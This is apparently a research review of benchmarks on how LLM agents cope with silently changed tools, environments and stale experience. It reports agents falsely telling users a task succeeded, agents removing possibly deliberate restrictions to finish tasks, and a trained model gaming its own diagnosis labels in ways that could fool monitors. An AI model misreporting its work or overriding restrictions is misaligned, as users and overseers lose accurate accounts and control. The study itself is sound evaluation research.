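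Ye also replaced the bare failure notice with a message that the tool was temporarily unavailable. This barely changed accuracy in GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, but only five GPT-5.5 runs and four DeepSeek runs used the new message. The word "temporarily" may also have given the agents a reason to try the old group again.

The models' patterns were similar in another harness, with four runs for each of three models. When the change was to C, Claude Opus 4.8 resembled GPT-5.5: it completed 99% of turns but also called other groups. But when A started working again, Claude Opus 4.8 made 97% of its lookup calls to A. Calling several groups is therefore not a fixed trait of a model.

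### Failed calls that an agent should repeat

Some failed calls should be retried, so a tester can't count every repeated call as a mistake. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) distinguishes three cases. If a server is briefly unavailable, the agent should repeat the call, provided that this is safe. If an argument is missing, the agent should correct the call. If the agent lacks permission, it should stop and tell the user.

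Models can also give up too soon. When a call failed with a temporary error, five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried it in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. Woo and colleagues mention another benchmark, Loud/Quiet, in which agents called the same tool three or more times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. That figure alone doesn't show how many of these calls were mistakes.

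The way the harness presents an error also affects how agents respond to it. Woo and colleagues gave models the same guidance on what to do after a failed call, but varied where the guidance appeared and whether the failed call stayed in the context. When the failed call was removed, Llama models often stopped when they should have continued. Keeping the call and adding the guidance in a new user message avoided this. On visible errors in the ToolMaze benchmark, this method raised success by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It had no measurable effect on Loud/Quiet, where some failures produce no error message. Because the guidance stated what to do next, these results show how well models use advice, not how well they diagnose a failure unaided.

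### Card sorting and tests of later models

Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, tested ten models on card sorting, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The best did at least as well as 11 people when the cards were described in text. Weaker models had more trouble with pictures of cards. Most of their errors came after they had found the right rule, when they drifted away from it or returned to a rule that feedback had already excluded. Automatic notes on the current rule and recent feedback helped somewhat.

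These results don't contradict the findings from the planet task. The card-sorting task gave reliable feedback and let the models reason before each choice, whereas the planet task gave noisy feedback and required a one-letter answer. Either difference could have affected the results, but because the tasks differed in both ways, comparing them doesn't show how much each difference mattered.

The type of error can be misleading too. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that most models made more perseverative errors, defined as applying the old rule after a change, than other errors. People showed the opposite pattern. If the definition includes the unavoidable first error after each change, a nearly perfect sorter would also make mostly perseverative errors, because it would make hardly any others.

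A low score can also mean that the model never learned the old rule. Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, tested small models that return a choice without writing any text. The best open model sorted 32.1% of cards correctly, when guessing would give 25%. The rules changed on a fixed schedule, whether or not the model had learned them, so this result is weak evidence about whether the models perseverate. The ranking also depended on how Hou turned the models' probabilities into choices. When each model always took its most probable option, a different model ranked first, with 34.3% correct.

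Later general models still have difficulty with hidden changes in a more demanding test, *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026). Agents chose among four actions in settings such as healthcare and cybersecurity. A hidden rule determined how good each action was, and agents could investigate it by testing cases of their own. Partway through, the rule changed so that one factor stopped mattering, another took its place, and a third had the opposite effect from before. On a scale where random choice scores 0 and perfect choice 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67 overall, GPT-6 Sol 62 and GPT-6 Luna 35.

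Six of the eight models had learned enough for their scores to fall clearly after the change, by an average of 26.9 points on the first batch of cases. Some of that loss was probably unavoidable, but by the end all six were still 7 to 19 points below their earlier level. Across all the models, scores averaged 6.2 points higher in runs without a change, although GPT-6 Sol's barely differed.

Wang, Lai and colleagues also asked agents to describe the rule before and after the change. The two descriptions were identical in 36.3% of eligible episodes, and in 65.6% of those for GPT-6 Luna. Agents found it harder to recognise that a known factor had reversed than that a factor had been replaced. Forcing them to test more cases didn't improve their scores, so they may have been choosing uninformative cases.

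### Which conclusion each measure permits

Suppose a tool stops working, another replaces it, and failures are always visible. Three imaginary agents then take ten turns each. The first uses the old tool three times and the new one seven times. The second uses the old tool once, the new one once, and then the old one eight times. The third calls both tools on every turn.

| Agent | Perseveration length | Lose-shift rate | Turns completed | Share of calls to the new tool |
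|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches late | 3 | 33% | 7 | 70% |
| Switches, then relapses | 1 | 13% | 1 | 10% |
| Calls both tools | Not defined | Not defined | 10 | 50% |

Perseveration length measures how long an agent takes to leave the old option for the first time. It doesn't count later returns to that option, so the second agent scores best on this measure even though it completes only one turn.

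The lose-shift rate measures how strongly a loss affects the next choice. A tester has to judge it against the noise in the feedback and also report switching after wins. Regret measures how much expected reward the agent loses through its choices. It includes losses from relapses, but it can't distinguish an agent that keeps following an old rule from one that chooses at random.

Task completion may be the only measure a user needs, but it can miss wasted calls, as it did with the third agent. The share of calls to the new tool shows them.

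## Finding where adaptation breaks down in software tasks

In the tests with planets and interchangeable tools, the tester designs the task and so knows in advance which old rule the agent may keep using. In ordinary software work, however, an agent can usually do a job in several ways, and each way depends on conditions that nobody wrote down, such as a folder that accepts new files. To test for outdated rules there, the tester first has to find out what the agent assumes.

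### Making one assumption false

In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) automate this search with a method called AGNI. It applies to agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Each task consists of an instruction, a software environment and automatic checks on the result.

Suppose an agent solves a task by writing its output to the folder /workspace. The instruction did not guarantee that the folder would accept new files. AGNI makes the folder read-only without changing the instruction or the checks. The agent can still succeed, for instance by restoring write access first, but its old sequence of commands no longer works.

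The method has five steps:

1. GPT-5.5 attempts the original task eight times. AGNI drops the task if every attempt fails.
2. GPT-5.5 reads these runs and lists the assumptions behind them: what the agent expects to find, which tools it can use, what it may do and how the system will respond.
3. It proposes changes that would each make one assumption false, then builds the altered environment and a new solution to go with it.
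4. AGNI keeps the altered task only if the original reference solution now fails and the new solution works.
5. GPT-5.5 attempts the altered task eight times. AGNI keeps it only if at least one attempt succeeds, every successful attempt deals with the change, and no attempt cheats the checks.

These steps meet most of the conditions for calling persistence an error, although GPT-5.5 may be capable of the better action when a weaker model is not. The old rule is mostly in the model's weights, because the agent starts each run fresh. The agent treats /workspace as writable because such folders usually are.

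Singh and colleagues compare three versions of each task: the original, the altered one, and a disclosed one whose instruction states the change but gives no advice on handling it. If P is the share of attempts that succeed, then

adaptation gap = P(original) − P(altered)

recovery fraction = (P(disclosed) − P(altered)) / adaptation gap

For example, an agent that succeeds on 90% of original tasks, 50% of altered tasks and 80% of disclosed tasks has an adaptation gap of 40 percentage points. Disclosure recovers 30 of them, so the recovery fraction is 75%.

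### Results for seven models

The researchers tested seven models on three sets of task pairs. On the first set, with 140 pairs, average success fell from 84.1% to 53.4%. The last column below divides success on the altered tasks by success on the originals.

| Model | Original | Altered | Gap (points) | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% | 22.5 | 77% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% | 32.6 | 66% |
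| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% | 18.0 | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% | 15.1 | 83% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% | 49.2 | 37% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% | 36.4 | 49% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% | 40.9 | 37% |

Success on the original tasks does not reliably predict how well a model adapts. GPT-5.4-mini scored slightly higher than Kimi-2.6 on the originals but 13 points lower on the altered versions.

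Comparing gaps can also mislead when models start from different levels. On the hardest set, GPT-OSS-120B fell from 28.0% to 13.3%, a gap of 14.7 points, while GPT-5.4-mini fell from 75.9% to 46.6%, a gap of 29.3 points. GPT-OSS-120B has the smaller gap, but its success rate fell by more than half, while GPT-5.4-mini's fell by less than two fifths.

AGNI's task selection also affects the size of the gap. Step 4 discards every change after which the reference solution still works, so the average gap is larger than it would be for arbitrary changes to a computer. Step 5 discards changes that GPT-5.5 never overcame, which makes the gap smaller. Singh and colleagues then picked a mix of mild and severe changes for the final sets. The average drop of 30.7 points therefore doesn't estimate how often a software update will make an agent fail.

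Comparisons between models are more reliable, because all seven faced the same tasks. The assumptions came from GPT-5.5's runs, but the changes were relevant to the other models too. On every set, at least 90% of each model's runs used the altered component, and very few successful runs avoided it. The changes also look fairly realistic. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, rated 72% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for how plausibly they could occur in practice.

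More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on altered tasks rose from 41.5% at low effort to 61.9% at high effort, and its gap shrank by 11 points. Kimi-2.6, however, did best on altered tasks at medium effort and slightly worse at high effort.

Disclosing the change recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59.2% and 82.1% for individual models. So the agents could usually do the altered task once they knew about the change. This doesn't establish that they had failed to notice it in the undisclosed version, because disclosure also tells an agent what is causing the problem, and does so before the agent commits to a plan.

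### From seeing a change to acting on it

To find out where the undisclosed runs failed, Singh and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label each step of each run. Four of the labels mark stages on the way to a successful adaptation:

- **Observed.** The terminal's output contains evidence of the change.
- **Recognised.** The agent treats that evidence as unexpected.
- **Diagnosed.** The agent identifies the changed condition well enough to guide a response.
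- **Revised.** A different approach gets past the obstacle and still serves the original task.

An error message on the screen is enough for only the first stage. The last stage requires that the new command work, not just that the agent try one.

| Stage reached on the first task set | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the change | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed it | 78.5% | 55.3% |
| Revised the strategy | 77.5% | 47.1% |
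| Completed the task | 74.5% | 35.5% |

The two models recognised the change about equally often. Grok-4.20's largest drop came at the next stage, where it often failed to work out the cause and so had no correct explanation to act on. This differs from the failed overrides in card sorting, where a subject may know the new rule and still not follow it.

It also retried a failed approach, or a trivial variation of it, in 41% of runs, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. After one such retry, its next step was another 45% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

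All seven models succeeded more often when they diagnosed the change. Grok-4.20 completed 64% of the tasks when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis and 20% when it revised without one. Some of this difference may arise because changes that are easy to diagnose are also easy to fix.

Individual runs show what stopping at each stage looks like. In one task, the agent had to build a login service, and a hidden setting made the finished program crash on starting. In one run, GPT-5.5 checked that the program file existed and declared the job done without starting the program, so it never observed the error. In another, it started the program, read the error message and fixed the setting.

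A second task was to count the error lines in some log files. AGNI had stored the same text in a different encoding, so the usual search command reported zero matches. A GPT-5.5 run identified the zeros as suspicious, but it repeated the search without diagnosing the problem and concluded that the logs contained no error lines. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini inspected the raw bytes and got the right counts.

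In a third task, the agent had to repair pip, a program that installs software packages. A line in a configuration file stopped pip from looking for packages online. In one run, GPT-OSS-120B blamed the Python version without checking and stopped while installation was still failing. In another run, it found the line and removed it.

An agent can correctly identify a problem and still fail to fix it. In a task about recovering lost edits to a website, the version-control program Git automatically reapplied an earlier decision to keep an old biography. In one run, Kimi-2.6 noticed that the old text was still there, but accepted Git's report that the conflict was resolved and saved the old text.

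In three of these four tasks, another run of the same model succeeded, so a lack of skill can't fully explain the failures. The failures also need different remedies. Requiring the agent to start whatever it builds would have exposed the crash, but the agent with the broken pip had already seen the error and needed a better way to look for the cause.

The stage labels have weaknesses. GPT-5.5 built the tasks, judged the runs and was also one of the models tested. It had to infer recognition and diagnosis from visible reasoning and commands, so a model that writes little about its reasoning may get too little credit.

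Other experiments also suggest that agents often see evidence without using it. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of terminal agents. On one benchmark, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. In 97.5% of runs on another, GPT-OSS-120B saw documentation for a command that returns the full solution, but it called the command in only 0.5%. These figures are weaker evidence of a failure to adapt than ignored error messages would be. An agent may have a good reason not to use a planted answer, since using it could look like cheating.

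*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) comes closer to measuring the failure itself. It tested agents in simulated physical environments by asking them about a fact before they acted, after they acted and after they received feedback. The agents formed a strong wrong belief when they acted, and the feedback barely weakened it.

The AGNI scores also don't measure whether the agent *should* remove an obstacle. Restoring write access to a folder, or deleting the line that restricts pip, counts as a successful adaptation, but on a company's computer either restriction may be deliberate. A high score therefore can't show that an agent would distinguish an accidental obstacle from a deliberate restriction. Singh and colleagues suggest testing this separately by planting access boundaries.

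### What training changes

Singh and colleagues also trained small models to see whether practice improves adaptation. Their main method, GRPO, is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task and makes the more successful ones more likely. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on the first task set. None of the test tasks appeared in training.

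| Training | Original | Altered | Gap (points) | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 36.3% | 7.1% | 29.2 | 20% |
| GRPO on ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 45.8 | 20% |
| ECHO on ordinary tasks | 68.7% | 26.3% | 42.4 | 38% |
| GRPO, half the tasks altered | 56.2% | 27.6% | 28.6 | 49% |
| GRPO, each task in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 30.4 | 49% |
| The same, also naming the purpose of each action | 64.3% | 37.9% | 26.4 | 59% |

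Ordinary reinforcement learning raised success on both versions and widened the gap from 29.2 to 45.8 points. The last column shows that the model kept about a fifth of its success when tasks changed, both before and after training, which suggests that training did not make it more rigid. It had learned to do many more tasks in their usual form but was no better at coping when that form changed.

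ECHO also trains the model to predict what the terminal will print. It looks almost as bad as GRPO when measured by the gap, but it keeps nearly twice the share of its success. Learning what commands do may therefore help a model adapt, although this comparison alone can't establish that as the reason.

Training on altered environments helped much more. All the training sets contained 8,000 tasks, so the improvement didn't come from extra data. Presenting each task in both its original and altered forms gave slightly higher success on both versions than using different tasks for each form.

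In the last row, the model also had to label every command with one of five purposes: execute, inspect, diagnose, revise or verify. Asking for these labels only at test time raised success on altered tasks from 29.5% to 32.6%. Training with them from the start raised it to 37.9%.

Rewarding the labels directly was less successful. One scheme rewarded the model for trying new fixes after it had labelled an action "diagnose" or "revise". Under this scheme, after a failed command, the model used one of those labels within two calls 88% of the time, up from 32%. But 41% of its commands failed, up from 17%, and success on altered tasks fell to 25.1%. A team that monitors an agent by counting its stated diagnoses could mistake this for progress.

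The gains were small on tasks from a different source. Training on paired versions raised Qwen3-8B's success on altered tasks from that source from 2.7% to 5.0%, and that of the larger Qwen3-14B from 2.9% to 5.5%. AGNI also generated the changes for both training and testing, so the models may partly have learned which kinds of change to expect, and they could still fail on kinds that AGNI never produces.

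Engländer and colleagues found a related drawback of narrow training. They trained one copy of a model on everyday tasks in simulated apps and another on a broader range of terminal tasks, then tested both on the apps. The narrowly trained copy solved more tasks with one attempt per task (44.2% against 34.5%). But it used the planted solutions less often, and it solved slightly fewer tasks with ten attempts (65.8% against 69.0%), apparently because its attempts were less varied.

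### Tools whose names change during a session

AGNI's changes are in place before the agent starts. To see how agents give up something they learned only minutes earlier, the tester has to make a change during the session. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) does this with 28 tools for jobs such as reading files and checking network connections. It replaces each tool's name with a meaningless code, so an agent must try the tools to find out what they do. An episode is five tasks in a row, with up to 100 actions each, and counts as complete only if the agent solves all five.

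Between tasks, the benchmark can silently shuffle the names of seven tools. It can also make a valid call time out with 15% probability, or require the agent to finish certain sequences within ten steps.

| Condition | Episodes completed, average of 15 models | Episodes completed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal tool names | 93% | 100% |
| Hidden names | 32% | 100% |
| Hidden names and reassignment | 23% | 100% |
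| Hidden names and random timeouts | 26% | 100% |
| Hidden names and time limits | 19% | 70% |
| Hidden names and all three | 3% | 0% |

Most of the drop from 93% to 3% has nothing to do with outdated rules. Hiding the names accounts for 61 of the 90 points, before anything changes during the session. Reassignment alone lowers the average by another nine points. Many of the weaker models hardly ever completed an episode with hidden names, so reassignment could not lower their scores much further.

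Claude Sonnet 5 completed every episode under reassignment, so a current model can recover from this kind of change, but it needed many more actions to do so. Its completed episodes took an average of 26 actions with normal names, 116 with hidden names, and 194 with both hidden names and reassignment. When timeouts were added to these two difficulties, it completed no episodes, though it solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks. With both timeouts and reassignment, an agent that gets no useful answer has to decide whether to repeat the call or look for the tool elsewhere.

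Toh and colleagues also count *stale calls*, in which an agent uses a tool name as if it still referred to its previous tool. Some of these are unavoidable because agents aren't told when names are reassigned. Each task needs four tools and a quarter of the names are reassigned, so on average one needed tool per task is affected. The 20 episodes contain 80 tasks that follow a reassignment, so an agent that already knew all the tools and tried each old name once would make about 80 stale calls. Claude Sonnet 5 made 70, which doesn't suggest rigidity. Qwen 3.6 27B made 165, although it solved fewer tasks. GPT-5.4 Mini made only two, but it solved nothing and gave up early, so its low count doesn't show flexibility.

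In one run, a silent change trapped Qwen in a seven-step loop. The agent had been using a certain tool name to search for files, but after a reassignment, that name returned an empty list instead of an error. The agent assumed its search pattern was wrong and kept calling the same tool with other patterns. An empty list is a normal search result, so the agent could explain each failure without questioning the tool.

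### A cheaper way to find a moved tool

Even the successful agents searched inefficiently. Suppose that name A used to read files, B listed users and C tested network connections. After a reassignment, A tests connections, B reads files and C lists users. An agent that wants to read a file can proceed as follows:

1. It calls A and gets a connection test.
2. The connection test used to be at C, so it calls C and gets the list of users.
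3. The list of users used to be at B, so it calls B and can read the file.

Toh and colleagues call this *cycle tracing*. The agent needs only its old list of names and the labels in the output, which identify the tool that answered. It doesn't have to know that the names moved in a loop.

With seven names in the loop, tracing takes at most six extra calls. The probability that at least one of a task's four tools has moved is 0.708, so the expected extra cost per task is

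0.708 × 6 ≈ 4.25 calls

Trying the other names at random would take about 14 extra calls to find one tool.

At its highest reasoning effort, Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 36.9 actions per task with reassignment and 16.4 without, excluding the first task. The difference of 20.6 actions is almost five times the number expected for tracing. Toh and colleagues put the ratio at 7.5, but they count every action beyond the minimum needed to solve the task, including actions on tools the agent hadn't tried yet, which it would have needed even without reassignment.

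After discovering a changed name, Claude Sonnet 5 called the next name in the chain within three actions 14.1% of the time, compared with the 10.6% it would have achieved by choosing at random among the names it knew. Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better than chance. More reasoning reduced failed searches, and Claude Sonnet 5's completion rate under reassignment rose from 60% at low effort to 100% at high effort, but the model didn't follow the chain more often.

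These agents had noticed the change and were no longer tied to the old name, but they didn't use the rest of their old knowledge to find the new one. Cycle tracing itself has little practical use, because real software updates seldom shuffle names in a loop. More generally, an agent can succeed at every task and still adapt poorly, and counting its actions is the only way to detect this.

### Rules that were never right

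An agent that has to discover how an environment works can also settle on a wrong rule at the start. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, tested five models in a grid game where the agent sees only the squares around it and must collect three keys and open a door. Some squares follow a hidden rule. If the agent has plenty of energy, using such a square produces a key half the time. If its energy is low and a hazard is next to the square, the square turns into another hazard. Otherwise it becomes empty.

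Suppose an agent uses one of these squares early on, gets a key and concludes that such squares contain keys. That policy is mistaken, and acting on it later, with little energy left, could create a hazard. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka report that some agents committed too firmly to early hypotheses of this kind. They observed this by reading the runs, and they give no figure for how often it happened.

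The success rates don't show where adaptation breaks down. The best model on the smallest grid won 50% of games and the best on the largest won 38%, but the agents also had to cope with noisy observations, failed moves, spreading hazards and rule changes. The agent's actions become less reliable after every 100 steps, but the four models that won regularly took an average of between 23 and 85 steps to win. Most of their wins probably came before the first drop in reliability, so the success rates are weak evidence of how well the models adapt to it.

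Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) found that models playing repeated games often settle early on a belief about their opponent and are unlikely to reconsider it if it is wrong. In more ambiguous games, the same models made the opposite mistake and abandoned correct beliefs. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), the first results overwrote most of the models' prior beliefs, which rules out a stubborn attachment to them in those tasks.

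It is also hard to tell from an agent's internal activity whether it has settled on the wrong idea. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026) ran an older model, Llama-3.1-70B, ten times on each of 100 questions and compared its internal activity across runs. When the activity was similar by the fourth step, the runs tended to end up similar in length. But activity was about as similar on questions the model consistently got wrong as on those it got right. The measure can therefore show that an agent has settled on an idea, but someone still has to check whether the idea is right.

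One experiment contains a mistaken rule and a stale one in the same task. In *EvoBelief*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5 a series of 40 episodes with a locked red door and three keys. The red key never opens the door. The blue key opens it for the first 20 episodes, and then, without notice, only the green key works. An agent that reaches for the red key is following a mistaken rule, and one that keeps using the blue key after episode 20 is following a stale one. The two main versions of the task add another trap. In one, the agent can lift a box only while the door is shut.

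An agent that relied on the model's built-in expectations solved between 0% and 2% of episodes in these two versions. EvoBelief stores what the agent learns as testable claims of the form "under this condition, this action has this result". The agent may not treat a claim as established until it has held in several independent tests. Later counterexamples narrow, suspend or remove the claim. With EvoBelief, the agent solved 62% of episodes before the switch and 95% after it in one version, and 78% before and 82% after in the other.

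The agent spent many early episodes on experiments and had learned the other hidden rules by the time the key changed, so the rise from 62% to 95% doesn't mean that the switch made the task easier. A tester who compared only the averages before and after the change could miss the stale rule, because it lowered the average much less than correcting the mistaken rules raised it. The stale rule is visible in the records of individual rules, which show that the blue key's failures led the agent to drop it, start experimenting again and establish a new one.

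When Wang, Yuan and colleagues stopped the agent from running experiments, it never gathered enough support for the rules that mattered, and its success fell to the level achieved with the model's built-in expectations alone. But the method decides by counting confirmations and counterexamples, which suits a world where the right key always works. They acknowledge that noisier environments would need statistical tests instead, and that experiments there can be costly or impossible to undo.

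## Testing what an agent does with the record of its own past actions

Language models tend to continue patterns in their input, which for an agent includes the record of its own earlier actions. An agent can therefore behave much as the repetition account of habit predicts, even though its weights stay fixed. This kind of habit is easier to test than one in the weights, because the tester can change or remove the record without changing the model.

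### Copying earlier actions

Developers often put a few worked examples in a model's input so that the model will imitate them. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, argue that an agent imitates its own earlier replies in the same way, which they call *conversational inertia*. They tested three models on eight tasks, including mazes, shopping websites and household chores, and varied how much of the history each model received.

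| History in the context | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.1-8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every earlier turn | 54.4 | 48.3 | 64.6 |
| The latest 6 turns | 64.9 | 58.6 | 66.0 |
| Up to 12 turns, then a cut back to the latest one | 68.9 | 59.2 | 71.1 |

All three models had their lowest average scores with the full history, even though a longer history contains more information about the environment. In the maze, Qwen scored 39 with the full history and 83 when its history was periodically cut. But cutting also removes useful information, and GPT-4o-mini did better on the shopping and household tasks with the full history.

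To check whether imitation was involved, Wan and colleagues measured *attention*, which is how heavily a model weights different parts of its input. When a model produced the tenth word of a reply, it drew heavily on words near the tenth position of its earlier replies. As the history grew, attention to the model's own replies increased, while attention to incoming messages stayed about the same. This is the pattern to expect from a model that copies itself, but it doesn't prove that copying lowered the scores.

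Wan and colleagues then trained each model to prefer the action it had chosen with a short history over the one it had chosen with a long history, without using any information about which was better. This raised Qwen's average from 68.9 to 72.5 with the periodic cut, but Llama's only from 59.2 to 59.8. They mention a possible mechanism, *induction heads*, which are parts of a network that find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what followed it. Their evidence that induction heads are involved is indirect.

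Stored memory has a similar effect across tasks. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied agents that retrieve records of similar past tasks as examples. The more a new task resembled a stored one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, which the paper calls *experience-following*. Whether this helps depends on what the agent has stored. An agent that wrote code to answer questions about hospital records got 16.9% right with a fixed set of correct examples, 13.0% when it also stored every run, and 38.9% when it stored only runs that produced the correct answer.

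Xiong and colleagues tested a driving agent by keeping the same retrieved examples but replacing the agent's stored outputs with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and the advantage grew over time when the agent was storing all its runs. The stored errors were therefore lowering its performance, and the agent was adding new ones.

A check when a record is stored can't detect that it will later go out of date. Deleting records after tasks that used them go badly might remove such records. This raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% in the hospital task, but it required a reliable judge. When a language model was the judge for an agent that identified network attacks, the same kind of deletion lowered accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1%.

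Old information can also make it harder to retrieve the new. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models a stream of updates, like successive blood pressure readings, and asked for the latest value of each item. With 46 items and between 3 and 400 updates for each, accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of updates doubled. The wrong answers were mostly values that later updates had replaced. More updates reduced accuracy even when the input stayed the same length, and telling the models to ignore earlier values barely helped. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and the larger ones did better, so current models may handle more updates.

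### A field that changes its name

In these experiments, the way to do the task stayed the same, but Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, changed it after the agent had succeeded. In their main example, an agent successfully schedules a meeting by entering the participants in a field called *attendees*. The calendar service then renames the field to *guests* without announcing it. With the next request, the agent receives an up-to-date tool definition that lists *guests*, but it fills in *attendees* again. The service accepts the call, ignores the unknown field and stores a meeting without participants. The agent tells the user that it has scheduled the meeting. An agent without the earlier task in its record uses *guests* and succeeds.

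Real interfaces have similar traps. Xu and colleagues found that priority 1 is the highest in some interfaces to the task manager Todoist and the lowest in others. They also cite a test in which four of five commercial services ignored an unknown parameter without reporting an error.

Xu and colleagues built a calendar, a task list and a mail client, each in two versions that differed in one detail. Some changes were visible in the tool definition, such as a renamed field or new priority labels. In others, a number kept its range but changed its meaning, such as day 0 meaning Sunday in one version and Monday in the other. An agent first completed one task live, and the attempt counted only if it succeeded. It then did a similar task on the same version (valid experience) or the other version (out-of-date experience). Another agent did only the final task. They ran each change in both directions,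 so a preference for one version couldn't explain the results. The agents could always search the current documentation and look up what the service had stored.

| What the agent could find out before acting | No experience | Valid experience | Out-of-date experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete documentation: a number's range but not its meaning | 63% | 100% | 23% |
| Complete documentation, and the tool definition lists the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 49% |
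| Complete documentation, which alone gives the new field or value | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| Complete documentation, which alone gives the number's new meaning | 88% | 100% | 42% |

When the documentation was incomplete, the request for the earlier task stated what the month number meant, so only experienced agents had this information. The others followed the usual convention. They always succeeded when January was month 1, but only 40% of the time when it was month 0.

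Relying on experience was sensible in this condition unless changes were very common. If the service changes between tasks with probability p, an experienced agent succeeds in a fraction 1 − 0.77p of tasks, which is above 63% as long as p is below 0.48. The agent's first wrong entry is excusable, because nothing it could read beforehand would have revealed the change. Its mistake is to report success without checking what the service stored. Agents have less excuse when the documentation is complete. Newcomers then nearly always succeed, so experience mainly saves effort, and an agent can find the correct answer with one search or already has it in the input.

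Nearly all the failures looked like successes to the user. With out-of-date experience and complete documentation, agents reported the task as done in 347 of 348 failed runs. With incomplete documentation, they did so in 92%. A change detector that counts these reports would miss those failures.

### Why experienced agents missed the change

Experience made agents much less likely to search the documentation. When only the documentation listed the fields, agents without experience searched it before their first entry in every run. Agents with out-of-date experience searched it in at most 6% of runs in any condition. Agents with valid experience also rarely searched, and the two experienced groups referred to the earlier task about equally often in their visible reasoning. Nothing in their behaviour suggested that they could tell whether their experience was out of date.

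Old documentation left in the conversation can't explain most of the cases where agents repeated an old field. In 135 of 144 earlier tasks with a renamed field or changed structure, the agent hadn't consulted any documentation, yet it still repeated the old field in 61% of those 135 tasks. The agents didn't always overlook the change, either. In one run, GLM-5.3-Flash observed that the definition no longer listed a field and used it anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

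The difference between successful and failed runs was usually a *read-back*, in which the agent checks the stored result instead of relying on the message that the service accepted its call. When the tool definition or the documentation showed the change, 281 of 350 runs began with the old usage. Of these, 94 of the 97 runs that included a read-back after the first entry succeeded, compared with one of the other 184.

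This also explains much of the difference between models. Qwen3.8-Flash started with the old usage in 88% of these runs, but always read back and recovered. MiniMax-M3 never read back and succeeded in 5%. An average over the six models is therefore a poor guide to any one of them.

More experience made the problem worse. As the number of earlier tasks rose from one to three to ten, the success rate after a change fell from 46% to 33% to 26%, and agents went from searching the documentation in 4% of runs to never searching it. When nothing had changed, the success rate stayed at 97% or higher. People who practised the water-jar problems also had more trouble when the old method stopped working, but the cause may be different.

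Xu and colleagues tested other ways of storing experience. The final request referred back to the earlier task, for example by asking for a meeting "with my review panel", so that agents would need their memory of it. Agents that had not done the earlier task succeeded in at most 10% of cases.

| Where the experience was | Success with valid experience | Success with out-of-date experience | Loss (points) |
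|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier conversation | 100% | 47% | 53 |
| Memory file | 99% | 72% | 27 |
| Notes retrieved from that file | 96% | 76% | 20 |
| Saved script with a note | 91% | 61% | 30 |

The memories usually supplied the right content, such as the names of the panel members, but the agents entered it in the old way. Agents with notes searched the documentation more often and lost less than agents with the full conversation. Xu and colleagues did not test whether the extra searches caused the smaller loss.

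### What helped after a silent change

The next table compares remedies for agents whose conversation contains out-of-date experience. For reference, agents with valid experience needed about three model calls per task.

| Addition | Success, complete documentation | Model calls | Success, incomplete documentation | Model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 4.0 | 23% | 4.8 |
| Version number and update notice | 50% | 3.9 | Not tested | |
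| Instruction in the system prompt to read the documentation | 29% | 4.0 | Not tested | |
| The same instruction beside the request | 99% | 3.7 | 25% | 5.1 |
| The documentation itself beside the request | 99% | 2.9 | Not tested | |
| Service returns the stored record after each entry | 79% | 4.6 | Not tested | |
| Instruction to read back and correct | 91% | 6.5 | 69% | 10.6 |

The update notice stated that the service had changed and referred agents to the documentation, but it didn't state what had changed. This may be why it helped so little. In the AGNI tests, by contrast, disclosing the change recovered most of the lost success. An agent confident in its old call may see no reason to check the documentation after a general notice.

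The *system prompt* holds the standing instructions at the start of the context. When it told agents to read the documentation, they did so in 98% of the earlier tasks but in only 4% of the final ones. The instruction may have done harm because the conversation now contained the old version's documentation as well as the old call. Placed beside the final request, the same instruction made every agent search. Searching was enough when the documentation contained the answer, but almost useless when it didn't. When nothing had changed and the agents' experience was still valid, the instruction beside the request raised the number of calls from 2.9 to 3.6 and the amount of input text by 40%.

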